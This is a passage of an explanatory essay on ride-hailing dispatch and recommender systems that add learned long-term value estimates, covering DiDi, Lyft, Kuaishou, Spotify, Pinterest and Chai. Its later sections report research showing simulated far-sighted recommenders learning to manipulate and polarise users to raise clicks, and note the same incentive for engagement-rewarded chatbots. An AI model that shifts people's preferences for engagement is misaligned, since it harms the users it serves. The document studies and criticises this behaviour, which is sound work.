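DiDi's dispatch system originally broadcast each passenger's order to all nearby drivers, and the first to accept got the trip. It later switched to central matching, collecting open orders and free drivers for a few seconds and then pairing them all at once. This pairing is the fast layer. It uses a standard optimisation algorithm, not a learned policy, and on its own considers only the current batch. The slow layer is a learned estimate of how much a driver at a given location can expect to earn from then on. The system adds this estimate to the score of each possible pair.

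Qin, Tang and colleagues explain why the fast layer needs this help in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*. DiDi's basic version minimised the total distance drivers travelled to pick up passengers. If the algorithm instead scored pairs by fare to raise drivers' income, then when orders outnumbered drivers it would serve the most expensive orders first, send drivers a long way to reach them, and repeatedly ignore passengers who wanted short trips. Neither score reflects where a trip leaves the driver, even though a cheap trip to a busy district can earn the driver more over the day than an expensive trip to a place where nobody needs a car.

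DiDi began researching this problem in 2017 and deployed a first learned estimate in more than 20 large Chinese cities. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of a live system. It describes RLW, which runs in DiDi's markets outside China.

### Learning what a place is worth

DiDi's researchers treat each trip as an option, the kind of multi-step action described earlier. The state is the driver's location, in some versions together with the time of day. The reward is the fare, or zero while the driver waits. After a trip of k time steps from s to s′ with fare r, the estimate changes as follows:

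V(s) ← V(s) + α·[ r + γᵏ·V(s′) − V(s) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the change. The expression in square brackets, the temporal-difference error, is how much higher the trip's estimated value is than the old estimate for s. In *Value Function is All You Need*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use this error to train V1D3, the predecessor of RLW.

Suppose a driver's current location has an estimated value of 40, and a trip with a fare of 20 takes 10 steps and ends at a location with a value of 66. At γ = 0.99, the destination's discounted value is about 60, so the error is 20 + 60 − 40 = 40. With α = 0.1, the estimate for the starting location rises from 40 to 44. If the driver waits there for one step instead, the error is 0.99·40 − 40 = −0.4 and the estimate falls slightly. These updates therefore raise the estimates for places with plenty of good trips and lower them for places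 where drivers sit idle.

The estimate describes a single driver's prospects, as *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes of DiDi's earlier design, which optimised each driver's income separately. A district may look attractive to one driver but have too few orders for fifty who arrive together. Frequent updates reduce this problem. When Tang and colleagues added drivers to one spot in a simulated city, the estimates there and nearby soon fell. Adding 300 orders over four minutes raised the estimates. Both effects faded as the system matched the extra drivers and orders.

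RLW changes the update because drivers may refuse trips and passengers may cancel them. DiDi could not return the outcome of each trip to the estimator quickly enough, so RLW updates the estimate before the trip happens. It averages the results of a completed and a failed trip, weighted by the predicted probability of completion. An error in that prediction therefore affects both the match and the value estimate. RLW's published formulas also apply the discount factor γ once per transition, whether the driver takes a long trip or waits briefly. Compared with discounting a transition of k time steps by γᵏ, this favours long trips.

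RLW matches orders every two seconds and updates its values every ten seconds. Its slow layer is slow only in that its values account for outcomes hours ahead.

### How the value changes a match

V1D3 scores each pair of driver and order by the trip's temporal-difference error, r + γᵏ·V(s′) − V(s), which is the estimated advantage of taking the trip over staying put. The algorithm then finds the set of pairs with the highest total score, using each driver and each order at most once.

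RLW uses a more adjustable score, called the edge weight:

E = p · [ w₁·r* + w₂·(γV(s′) − V(s))* − w₃·f* ]

Here p is the predicted probability that the trip will be completed, and f is a penalty, such as the pickup distance. The asterisks mean that RLW rescales each quantity to between 0 and 1 based on recent values. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the importance of the fare, the long-run term and the penalty.

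A small example shows the effect of the long-run term. It omits the penalty and the rescaling, and weights the fare and the long-run term equally. Drivers A and B are both in places with a value of 40. One passenger offers a fare of 30 for a trip to a quiet suburb with a discounted value of 20. Another offers 20 for a trip to the city centre, which has a discounted value of 60. Driver A is close to both passengers and would complete either trip with probability 0.9. For driver B, who is further away, the probability is 0.6 because the passengers are more likely to cancel.

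| Pair | Score from fare alone | Score with long-run term |
|---|---|---|
| A and suburb | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × (30 + 20 − 40) = 9 |
| A and centre | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0.9 × (20 + 60 − 40) = 36 |
| B and suburb | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.6 × (30 + 20 − 40) = 6 |
| B and centre | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 0.6 × (20 + 60 − 40) = 24 |

On fares alone, the best matching sends A to the suburb and B to the centre, for a total of 39, compared with 36 if they swap trips. Adding the long-run term makes the swap better, with a total of 42 compared with 33. The more reliable driver now gets the cheaper trip because it leads to better work afterwards.

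If both drivers had the same chance of completing each trip, the two matchings would tie under either score, because both would include the same fares, destinations and starting places. The long-run term matters only when the pairs differ in some other way, such as pickup time, or when a driver or passenger is left over. If only driver A is free, the passenger going to the suburb scores higher on fare, but the one going to the centre scores higher on the long-run term. The passenger who isn't chosen has to wait. If instead there are more drivers than passengers, subtracting V(s) gives a higher score to the driver in the worse location, who has less to gain from waiting. Qin and colleagues consider this a benefit for fairness.

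The long-run term can have a lot of influence. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues tuned the weights in simulations of two cities, with w₁ and w₂ adding up to 1. Over the day, w₂ rose from 0.57 to 0.99 in the first city and from 0.24 to 0.81 in the second. They explain that early in the day the value estimate has few trips to learn from and is unreliable, so the system does better by relying more on fares.

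### The trial in five cities

Companies usually test a new feature by giving it to a random half of their users. This does not work for dispatch because both halves share the same drivers. If the new system brings more drivers to the city centre, passengers in the control group also find cars there, and the comparison understates the benefit. The new system might also take the best-placed drivers from the control group, which would exaggerate the benefit.

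DiDi therefore runs one system at a time across the whole city and alternates between systems. In the RLW trial, each system ran for three hours at a time over two weeks. The table gives the changes relative to DiDi's standard short-sighted system. The completion rate is the share of requests that end in a completed trip, and the answer rate is the share that a driver accepts.

| City | Driver income | Completion rate | Answer rate | Samples |
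|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | +1.98% | +0.26% | +0.09% | 4.46 million |
| II | +1.26% | +0.68% | +0.53% | 6.08 million |
| IV | +0.28% | +0.45% | +0.46% | 1.04 million |
| V | −0.74% | −0.82% | −0.87% | 0.47 million |
| VI | +0.15% | −1.10% | −0.30% | 0.19 million |
| Weighted average | +1.34% | +0.42% | +0.30% | |

The average gain of 1.34% in driver income comes mostly from Cities I and II, which supplied 86% of the samples. If each city counts equally, the average is about 0.6%. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues give no uncertainty ranges, so the small changes in the other three cities may be noise. They suggest that when drivers and orders are sparse, the short-sighted system already does nearly as well as possible. Another possible reason for the small changes is that the weight tuning they describe covered only Cities I and II.

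The gain in City I was less than half the 4.3% the researchers had found in simulation. The live trial used a limited version of RLW that had to follow business rules DiDi had tuned for the old system.

Alternating in time also introduces a bias, because drivers start each interval where the previous system left them. Suppose the new system adds 4 units of income, of which 3 arrive during its own hours and 1 arrives after the old system has taken over. The trial counts that last unit as the old system's income, so it measures a difference of 3 − 1 = 2, half the real gain. Longer intervals would reduce this error but make the comparison more sensitive to differences between days.

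In late December 2021, DiDi launched RLW fully in one large city. This left no control group there, so the researchers used 36 nearby cities to estimate what would have happened without the launch, and found an improvement of about 5.3%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1.3% because it combines performance measures in an undisclosed mix, rather than measuring driver income alone. The researchers attribute the larger effect partly to the bias of alternating trials, but also mention seasonal changes and warn that the system had been running for only a short time.

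### Lyft's version

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system at the American company Lyft. The system estimates a driver's future earnings by place and time, and scores each match by the fare plus the expected change in those earnings. In the paper's example, one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. earns $300 before logging off and another earns $150, so the value of that place and time is the average, $225. Lyft updates its estimates continuously from live trips. It chose a simple weighted sum over a neural network because its engineers wanted a transparent method for such a critical system.

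Lyft tested the system for about a month across all its regions in 2021, also by switching it on and off. After each switch to the new system, most measures took two to three hours to settle, because the system can move drivers only by assigning them requested trips. The researchers concluded that they needed intervals of more than four hours, and they discarded data from just before and after each switch. If DiDi's markets respond at a similar speed, its three-hour intervals ended at about the time the full effect appeared, which supports the view that its trial underestimated the gain.

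The share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13%. Cancellations by riders fell by 3%, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, and introduced the system in all its markets that year. Lyft does not report the change in drivers' earnings, which is DiDi's main measure, so the two trials do not show which system works better.

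An early version of Lyft's system recommended a noticeable number of poor matches. It did not account for some complexities of the market, such as drivers who are eligible for several types of ride or who receive their next trip before they finish the current one.

### GenMatch and the return to the current batch

More recent work at DiDi focuses on the short term. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes planning for a whole city over several hours from matching within a small area over about ten minutes. Its system, D2SN, handles the matching, and can leave an order open for a few more rounds if a closer driver may soon become free.

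*GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate steps of predicting, scoring and matching with one neural network. The network picks one driver-order pair at a time, removes every other pair with that driver or order, and repeats until none remain. It learns mainly from past matches that ended in completed trips.

In simulations of three cities, the two older value-based systems, RLW and V1D3, did slightly worse than DiDi's current production system. RLW's completion rate was 0.5% to 0.7% lower and its average pickup time 0.2% to 0.4% longer, and V1D3's results were similar. GenMatch did better than the production system in all three cities. In live tests in three cities, one of which had also been simulated, GenMatch raised the completion rate by 3.9% and driver income by 3.0%, and shortened pickup times by 1.8%.

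These results show that a long-run estimate doesn't make up for weaker predictions of whether drivers will accept and passengers will cancel. The estimate may still be useful, since GenMatch takes "future value" as an input. Liu and colleagues did not test RLW or V1D3 live. Their simulated cities also had only about 3,000 to 11,000 completed trips a day, and RLW had shown no clear gain in small markets in 2022. Their live tests alternated every hour, which suits a system that improves the current match but would hide most of the benefit of moving drivers to better places.

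### What the reward leaves out

The value estimate in these systems predicts fares and doesn't include riders' waiting time. Waiting affects the match only indirectly. A long pickup lowers the predicted chance that the trip is completed, because passengers who face a long wait often cancel. The system loses much less fare revenue when a passenger waits patiently than when one cancels.

RLW's penalty term can represent waiting more directly, but its weight depends on the tuning goal. The researchers give total driver income as an example of such a goal. The tuned weight for pickup distance was between 0.22 and 0.55 in City II, where passengers often cancelled, and at most 0.004 in City I. If driver income was the goal in both cities, short pickups counted only as far as they raised income. DiDi added separate rules for special cases, including orders that had already waited a very long time.

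The objective also adds up the income of all drivers, so it ignores how that income is distributed. If two drivers go from earning 100 each to earning 140 and 65, the total rises by 2.5% even though one driver's income falls by 35%. The preference for drivers in poor locations gives some protection, but it depends on where drivers are, not on how much they have earned that day. *LLM-ODDR*, a proposal to use language models for dispatch, lists income fairness among the aims that existing methods often overlook. The reward also leaves out drivers' fuel costs and whether a dissatisfied rider comes back. Some video feeds, by contrast, are trained on whether users return.

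None of these papers reports harm to riders or drivers from the omissions, but the RLW paper gives no figures for riders' waiting times or the spread of drivers' incomes, so its results could not reveal such harm. The closest thing to a measured harm is in the GenMatch simulations, where pickups took slightly longer on average. The papers come largely from the companies' own researchers, who chose which measures to publish.

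### What limits the slow layer

The long-run estimate only changes the scores of driver-passenger pairs that the system already considers feasible, so it can't send a driver wherever it is highest. Each pair needs a passenger who wants to make that trip. Even if Lyft's estimate for downtown New York is very high, the system can't bring more drivers there unless passengers are travelling in that direction. Drivers can also decline a trip, and passengers can cancel.

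RLW's rescaling adds another limit by keeping the long-run term between 0 and 1, so even a wildly inflated estimate for one district can't raise a pair's score by more than w₂. V1D3 has no such limit, so a large enough error can outweigh any fare.

Value estimates can influence where idle drivers go more than where dispatched drivers go, because idle drivers can go anywhere without a passenger. In simulation, Tang and colleagues compared V1D3 for directing idle drivers with a competition-winning system that always sent each car to the destination with the highest estimate. When they increased the number of managed cars from 100 to 2,000, average income per car fell by more than 15% under the other system but changed by less than 1% under V1D3. V1D3 updates its estimates between moves and chooses destinations partly at random, which keeps the cars from crowding into one place. In dispatch,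 the matching rules help prevent crowding, because ten drivers can't all go to the same district unless ten passengers want to go there.

These limits apply to each match separately and don't prevent a small bias from adding up over many matches. If the estimate for a suburb is too low, the system favours other passengers over those going there whenever drivers are scarce, and fewer drivers end up in the suburb. The system then collects less data to correct the estimate. Lyft reduces this problem by using trips in neighbouring areas to help update the estimate for a place that drivers rarely visit.

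## Video and audio feeds trained to bring users back

Unlike DiDi, some video and audio apps train their slow layer on whether users return, or on something close to it, such as how often a listener goes back to a podcast.

A feed's fast layer is usually a set of models that predict how a user will react to each candidate video, and a formula that combines the predictions into a ranking. It accounts only for the videos it is about to show. The slow layer estimates how the ranking will affect the user's later behaviour and uses that estimate to adjust the formula or the scores.

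A feed can influence what its users want to watch, whereas a dispatch system can do little to make people want more trips. A slow layer with a long enough horizon may therefore estimate that changing users' preferences will yield more reward than serving the preferences they already have.

### Setting the ranking weights at Kuaishou

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes RLUR, a system that the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou trains to shorten the time until each user's next visit. A session starts when a user opens the app and ends when they leave. During a session, the app repeatedly requests more videos, six at a time.

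At every request, eight models score each candidate video. They predict watch time and whether the user will give the video a short view or a long view, like it, follow its creator, forward it, comment on it or open the creator's page. RLUR's policy doesn't choose videos itself. It looks at the user's profile, recent behaviour and the candidates, and sets eight weights between 0 and 4. The score of video j is then

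f(j) = a₁·x₁(j) + a₂·x₂(j) + … + a₈·x₈(j)

where each x is a model's prediction and each a is the weight it receives. The six videos with the highest scores go to the user.

Suppose only two predictions matter, watch time and follows. Video A scores 0.9 for watch time and 0.1 for follows, and video B scores 0.6 and 0.5. With weights of 1 and 0.5, A ranks first by 0.95 to 0.85. If the policy raises the weight on follows to 2 and the predictions stay the same, B ranks first by 1.6 to 1.1. RLUR sets new weights at every request, so its slow layer acts as often as the fast one and is slow only in the sense that it accounts for outcomes further in the future.

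The reward is the return time T, the gap between the last request of one session and the first request of the next. Shorter is better, so the policy tries to minimise

T₁ + γ·T₂ + γ²·T₃ + …

where T₁ is the gap after the current session. Kuaishou uses γ = 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 sessions, or ten days for someone who opens the app twice a day.

RLUR applies this discount only when a session ends. If it discounted at every request, the return time after a 50-request session would count for only 8% of its full value when valued from the first request, and later sessions would count for almost nothing.

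### Late, noisy and biased rewards

The return time is known only hours or days after the videos that may have influenced it, and nobody knows which of them did. Cai and colleagues therefore add quicker rewards for watch time and for interactions such as likes, along with a small bonus for unfamiliar user histories to encourage exploration. A second value estimator, separate from the one for return time, predicts the sum of these rewards. The policy is trained on both estimates with equal weight, so it is still trained partly to increase watch time.

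The delay also means that the policy has often changed by the time a reward arrives, so the data describe choices it would no longer make. Standard methods for keeping a new policy close to the old one either failed to stabilise training or slowed learning too much. The researchers replaced them with a softer correction, intended to reduce the influence of data that fit the current policy poorly.

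Return times also depend on many things besides the feed, such as news events. To reduce this noise, RLUR divides each return time by a predicted return time. A separate model estimates the probability that the user will return within a fixed threshold, which is longer than 60% of return times. RLUR then multiplies the probability of a later return by the threshold to get the prediction. This prediction is a lower bound on the average return time, because every later return takes at least as long as the threshold.

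If the threshold is 20 hours, a frequent user with a 10% chance of a late return has a predicted return time of 2 hours, and an occasional user with an 80% chance has one of 16 hours. If the frequent user returns after 3 hours and the occasional user after 12, the ratios of actual to predicted time are 1.5 and 0.75. RLUR treats the occasional user's return as the better result, even though the absence was four times as long, because it was shorter than predicted. RLUR also caps the ratio at 3 so that one very long absence can't dominate training.

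Very active users return quickly whatever they see, and they supply much of the data. RLUR trains one policy for them and another for less active users, so that the habits of very active users do not determine what less active users see.

The researchers first tested these ideas in a simulator built from Kuaishou's public data. A version that learned only from return times and considered a single session brought users back after 2.00 days on average. Extending its horizon with γ = 0.9 reduced the average to 1.96 days, and the full system reduced it to 1.89. Kuaishou's usual method, an automated search for good ranking weights, averaged 2.04 days.

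### Other ways to look past the next click

The audio service Spotify takes a narrower approach to the future. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, start from the idea that a good recommendation helps a listener form a habit with one particular show. They value a recommendation as the product of two quantities:

- how much the recommendation raises the chance that the user listens to the show today;
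- how many more days of listening to that show, including today, follow if the user listens today than if they do not.

For a show the user has never tried, this becomes simple. People rarely find a specific new show on their own. When Spotify selected shows for some users but did not display the recommendations, those users were about a tenth as likely to discover the shows as users who saw them. The system can therefore ignore what would have happened without the recommendation and use

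score = clickiness × (1 + stickiness)

Clickiness is the predicted chance that the user will listen if Spotify recommends the show. Stickiness is the predicted number of days they will return to it over the following two months. A comedy show with a 10% chance of a first listen and two return days scores 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. A history series with a 6% chance and nine return days scores 0.06 × (1 + 9) = 0.6, so Spotify recommends the series even though the user is less likely to try it.

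Maystre and colleagues estimate that predicting listening to one show needs up to 120,000 times less data than predicting a user's total use of the app with a generic method. A single recommendation has a tiny effect on two months of total listening, but a much clearer effect on listening to the recommended show. Their model assumes that a user's chance of leaving Spotify doesn't depend on the recommendations, so unlike RLUR, it gives no direct credit for keeping someone on the app.

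*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to creators instead of shows. The Kuaishou researchers' method, RLIV-UA, estimates the long-run value of the relationship between one viewer and one creator, then uses the estimate to choose a multiplier for the ranking score of that creator's videos. Separate value estimators predict future clicks, substantial views, follows and gifts, which are virtual items that viewers send to live streamers.

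Weeks may pass between a user's encounters with the same creator, and Kuaishou can't store the full history of every user-creator pair. Using its logs, the researchers could match an encounter with the previous one only 47% of the time. They trained a network to predict the pair's state at the next encounter, so that the estimators can learn from every encounter immediately, including the first.

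The system with the shortest horizon is *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), built at Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images and videos. It considers only the current session, and its discount factor of 0.75 gives an effective horizon of four videos. The researchers turned Pinterest's existing one-step model into a simulated user and trained a value estimator on it. The reward for each video is the predicted probability that the user will save it. In use, the system ranks candidate videos directly by their estimated value for the rest of the session.

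### Results of the live tests

All four systems outperformed rankings that optimise for immediate responses or use a simple search for weights. The table gives the main results for the largest tests.

| System | Test | Change against the control group |
|---|---|---|
| RLUR, Kuaishou | More than 100 days; number of users not reported | Next-day retention +0.053%; seven-day retention +0.063%; daily users +0.2% |
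| Podcast ranking, Spotify | Nine weeks; one shelf on the home screen | Total podcast minutes in week 8 +1.7% |
| RLIV-UA, Kwai live streams | July to October 2024; over 20 million users in the treated group | Revenue +38.64%; users sending gifts each week +5.37% |
| RLIV-UA, Kuaishou feed | November to December 2024; 20% of users treated | Weekly retention +0.021%; watch time +0.131% |
| RecoMind, Pinterest | 40 million users | Videos watched for at least 10 seconds +15.81%; sessions with at least 10 interactions +4.71% |

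The retention gains are tiny in percentage terms. RLUR's 0.053% gain means at most about five extra people return the next day per 10,000 users. In the simulator, next-day retention rose from 58.7% to 61.8%, a relative gain about a hundred times as large.

Such small gains can still matter to a company of this size. *SWIM* (2026) reports that Kuaishou's main feed had more than 400 million daily users in 2026, each spending over two hours a day in the app. Of 400 million people, 0.053% is about 210,000. Li and colleagues overstate a 0.02% gain in retention when they describe it as millions of additional active users. Even if Kuaishou had a billion weekly users, that gain would amount to 200,000 people.

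SWIM uses best-of-N selection, choosing among about 70 candidate lists for each request. In a week-long test on 5% of Kuaishou's traffic, it raised a measure of seven-day retention by 0.048% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.09%). *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which tests another ranking method on a short-video platform, describes numerically small gains as common in mature systems.

Gains look much larger when measured on a narrower outcome. In an earlier one-week test, Spotify used a banner to recommend one podcast to each user. Among users for whom the competing methods chose different shows, the new ranking raised listening to the recommended show by 81% over 60 days. Fewer people tried the show than under the old ranking, but those who did stayed with it longer. The 1.7% gain in the table is for all podcast listening, most of which was unrelated to the shelf. That gain also took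 weeks to appear, so a short trial would have missed most of it.

Revenue rose 38.64% on Kwai, Kuaishou's app for markets outside China, but this estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 13% to 60%. The number of gift-givers rose by only 5.37%, so if the revenue came mainly from gifts, the average gift-giver spent about 32% more. The results do not show whether those viewers were happy with what they spent.

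RecoMind's gains were large partly because its control group saw videos ranked only by the predicted chance of a save, which is a poor way to maximise viewing. Saves, which both systems were designed to increase, rose by 3.69%.

Two other Pinterest studies use outcomes that respond faster than retention. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) trains the ranking system to predict whether users will return to images they have saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, it reports 0.95% to 1.42% more clicks on saved images during later visits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) finds that the number of "successful sessions", those with meaningful later engagement, correlates with weekly active users. This correlation makes successful sessions useful for predicting weekly active users, but it may weaken once a system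 starts optimising for them.

### The incentive to change the user

RLUR counts a return visit as a success whatever the reason for it. A user who enjoyed the last session and one who opens the app compulsively can have the same return time. If some people are easier to bring back than others, the system can improve its reward by finding better videos for its users or by changing them so that they are easier to bring back.

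*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) analyses this incentive with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob both click on three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends appear in the photos. The recommender has the same record for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for each user's actual interests.

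Once the diagram includes that variable, a recommendation can raise reward by two routes:

- recommendation now → click now → reward now
- recommendation now → changed interests → click later → reward later

Designers intend the first route. The second exists if what people see can change what they want. Its reward always arrives at a later step, so a ranker that maximises only the immediate reward gains nothing from it. A system that also counts later rewards has an incentive to influence the user's interests whenever some interests produce more engagement than others.

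Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. Tampering is learnable if changing users' interests can raise the expected reward. A system exploits it if, in at least one situation, its learned policy makes a different recommendation than a policy trained the same way in a world where recommendations could not change those interests.

The incentive grows with the horizon. Suppose a left-wing reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, and each right-wing article annoys them enough to raise their chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a tenth, from 40% to 44% the first time. Showing a right-wing article now loses 0.3 expected clicks but adds 0.04 to each later left-wing recommendation, so it increases total expected clicks if at least eight more recommendations follow. With 30 recommendations and a maximum click rate of 75%, a system that always shows left-wing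 articles can expect 12 clicks, while one that starts with seven right-wing articles reaches the maximum rate and can expect about 18.

The argument applies equally outside video and news, for example to a chatbot rewarded for longer conversations. Limiting the horizon, as MONA does, removes the direct incentive to change users, but short-sighted rankers can still change them by accident. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains that such rankers can also have incentives to manipulate within a single step. Clickbait, for example, earns its reward immediately. Companies also retrain and adjust their rankers repeatedly, and if they keep whichever version raises long-run use, this selection can favour versions that change people.

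### Polarising simulated readers

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learning system would find such a strategy. Their simulated recommender makes 30 choices, each time showing the user an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward of 1 for each click. Its discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end is worth almost as much as one at the start. Its only input is how many articles from each source it has shown and how many the user has clicked on.

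The simulation has five types of user. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for a centrist or right-wing one. The moderate left-wing user starts at 30%, 25% and 10% for left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist clicks on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the rest. Under a built-in rule, seeing an article from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule loosely on field research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

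The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the 30 steps, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles to find out what they liked. During the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles and got extra clicks from the users it had made more partisan. It did the reverse for right-wing users. Centrists, whom the simulated rule did not affect, received centrist articles.

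The learning system also used the polarising strategy on types of user that were not in its training. A simple comparison policy earned similar rewards without that strategy, by showing random articles for the first third of the time and then the source with the best record so far. The learning system still arrived at the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

Ordinary safeguards against reward tampering do not solve this problem, because the clicks are real and the system counts them correctly. One proposal is to reward the recommender for the engagement it would have received from the user as they originally were. This removes the benefit of changing people, but it penalises the recommender for keeping up with someone who has developed a new interest on their own.

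### Penalising shifts in preference

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues try to allow for such independent changes. They define a set of "safe shifts", changes in preference that designers are willing to trust, and penalise a recommender for moving users away from them. Their two reference points are the user's initial preferences and the "natural" shift, which they approximate by estimating how preferences would change if the user saw randomly chosen content.

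The training objective adds up three quantities with equal weight:

engagement under the user's current preferences + engagement under their initial preferences + engagement under their natural preferences

A video that appeals to a user only because the recommender has changed their tastes scores well on the first term and badly on the other two. To get a high total, the recommender must show videos that would also have appealed to the user without its influence.

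In the simulation, preferences are directions on a circle, and users start close to 130 degrees. They gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, but still give some weight to their current ones. The researchers made users more predictable near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement from users it moves there. They compared a myopic recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with a far-sighted one trained by reinforcement learning. The figures are averages over 1,000 simulated users.

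| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, looking further ahead raised engagement by 31%. It did so by driving users to one region of the circle, where they chose content they would previously have found worthless. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

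With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender protected the original preferences better than the myopic one. The long horizon had done damage only when the reward ignored changes in preference. Once the reward penalized those changes, looking ahead helped the recommender avoid them. Similarly, a longer horizon hurt the robot at the checkpoint only while its manager had the wrong reward.

The protection reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of 30% that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Kuaishou's researchers count a change of 0.01% in retention as statistically significant, so a company would need a strong reason to accept a loss anywhere near this size.

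A real platform can't observe preferences directly and must infer them from choices. The researchers also tested this case by training a model on 7,500 records of simulated users interacting with earlier recommenders. A penalised recommender trained on the model's predictions achieved a true total of 15.52, nearly as good as with perfect knowledge. The model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, although it still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

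Choosing the reference point also involves a value judgement. If people who saw random content would drift towards more extreme opinions, the penalty would treat that drift as safe.

### Evidence from live feeds

Both simulations assume that preferences move in ways a recommender can exploit. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into their users, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive. The results show that ordinary training can find such a strategy when one exists, but they do not estimate how often real people respond this way. *SimUSER* (2025) simulates users more realistically by using language models. After scrolling through more than 20 pages of only action and horror films, the simulated users tended to rate those genres higher. But this may only reproduce what the models learned about people from text.

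The live systems also have fewer ways to change people than the simulated ones. RLUR can adjust eight weights but can't select right-wing articles to show someone for a week. Spotify's score credits a recommendation only with later listening to the same show, so making a user more predictable in general doesn't raise the score. It does favour recommendations that create a lasting habit with that show, which is a change in behaviour, though one many listeners would welcome. RecoMind's four-video horizon leaves little time for a strategy that lowers engagement now to raise it later.

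A system with an incentive to manipulate users doesn't necessarily do so. It may have too little data or capacity to learn how, as Carroll and colleagues pointed out in a 2023 paper. Manipulation by a live feed is also hard to prove. Outsiders rarely get access to the ranking models, and a company that found evidence of manipulation would damage itself by publishing it. Researchers would also need to establish how the feed changed what users wanted and whether the change was harmful.

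A more positive argument for training on retention is that people may click on a misleading headline and regret it, but they are less likely to keep returning to an app that disappoints them. Some platforms turned to long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* offers some support for this argument. It reports that a short-video ranking system trained on users' answers to satisfaction questionnaires increased seven-day retention and watch time, as well as reported satisfaction, in a week-long live test (2026).

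This evidence supports an inference from satisfaction to retention, but it doesn't establish that training a system to raise retention will raise satisfaction, because habit and compulsion can also bring people back. Cai and colleagues say that retention reflects satisfaction, but their live results don't include a user survey. An average gain of 0.053% could come from slight changes in many people or large changes in a few.

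A large randomised field experiment supports one part of the concern, that a feed can turn a brief influence on its users into a lasting one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign produced and changed what it showed people. This made the platform more engaging, and the effect persisted after the campaign ended. Because the initial influence came from the platform's staff, the experiment did not test whether a recommender trained for long-term reward would learn to influence users this way on its own.

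Live tests can also find side effects that the main measures miss. Kuaishou's newer recommender, OneRec-V2, raised likes, follows, comments and forwards by 9.6% to 29.2%. But *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) also records a loss for creators, as views of new videos with little viewing history fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in its lighter version.

Changes in preference are harder to detect. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that live studies are limited by platform restrictions and short observation periods, while simulations can cover long periods but depend on their assumptions. A week-long test can measure watch time precisely and still be too short to show a gradual change in someone's interests.

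Platforms could get more direct evidence by asking people what they want from the feed. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on an app next month, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of how their preferences have changed. Because the answers would come from outside the engagement reward, platforms could use them to tell a satisfied user from one who returns out of compulsion. But a company that earns more when people stay longer would have a conflict of interest in acting on the answers.

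## Companion chatbots selected for longer conversations

Companion apps, like video feeds, try to bring people back, but their fast layer writes to the user directly. Chai Research runs an app in which users chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional people. Its main measure of success is the share of new users who send a message 30 days after joining. Measuring this takes a month and exposes users to any bad model under test, so Chai uses average conversation length as a proxy.

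*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the system Chai built to lengthen conversations and retain users. The fast layer is GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. It drafts four replies to each user message. The slow layer is a much smaller model, with 124 million parameters in most of the trials. It takes each draft and the end of the conversation as input and predicts whether the user will keep talking. The app sends the draft with the highest score, but the scores are never used to update GPT-J.

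### How K sets the horizon

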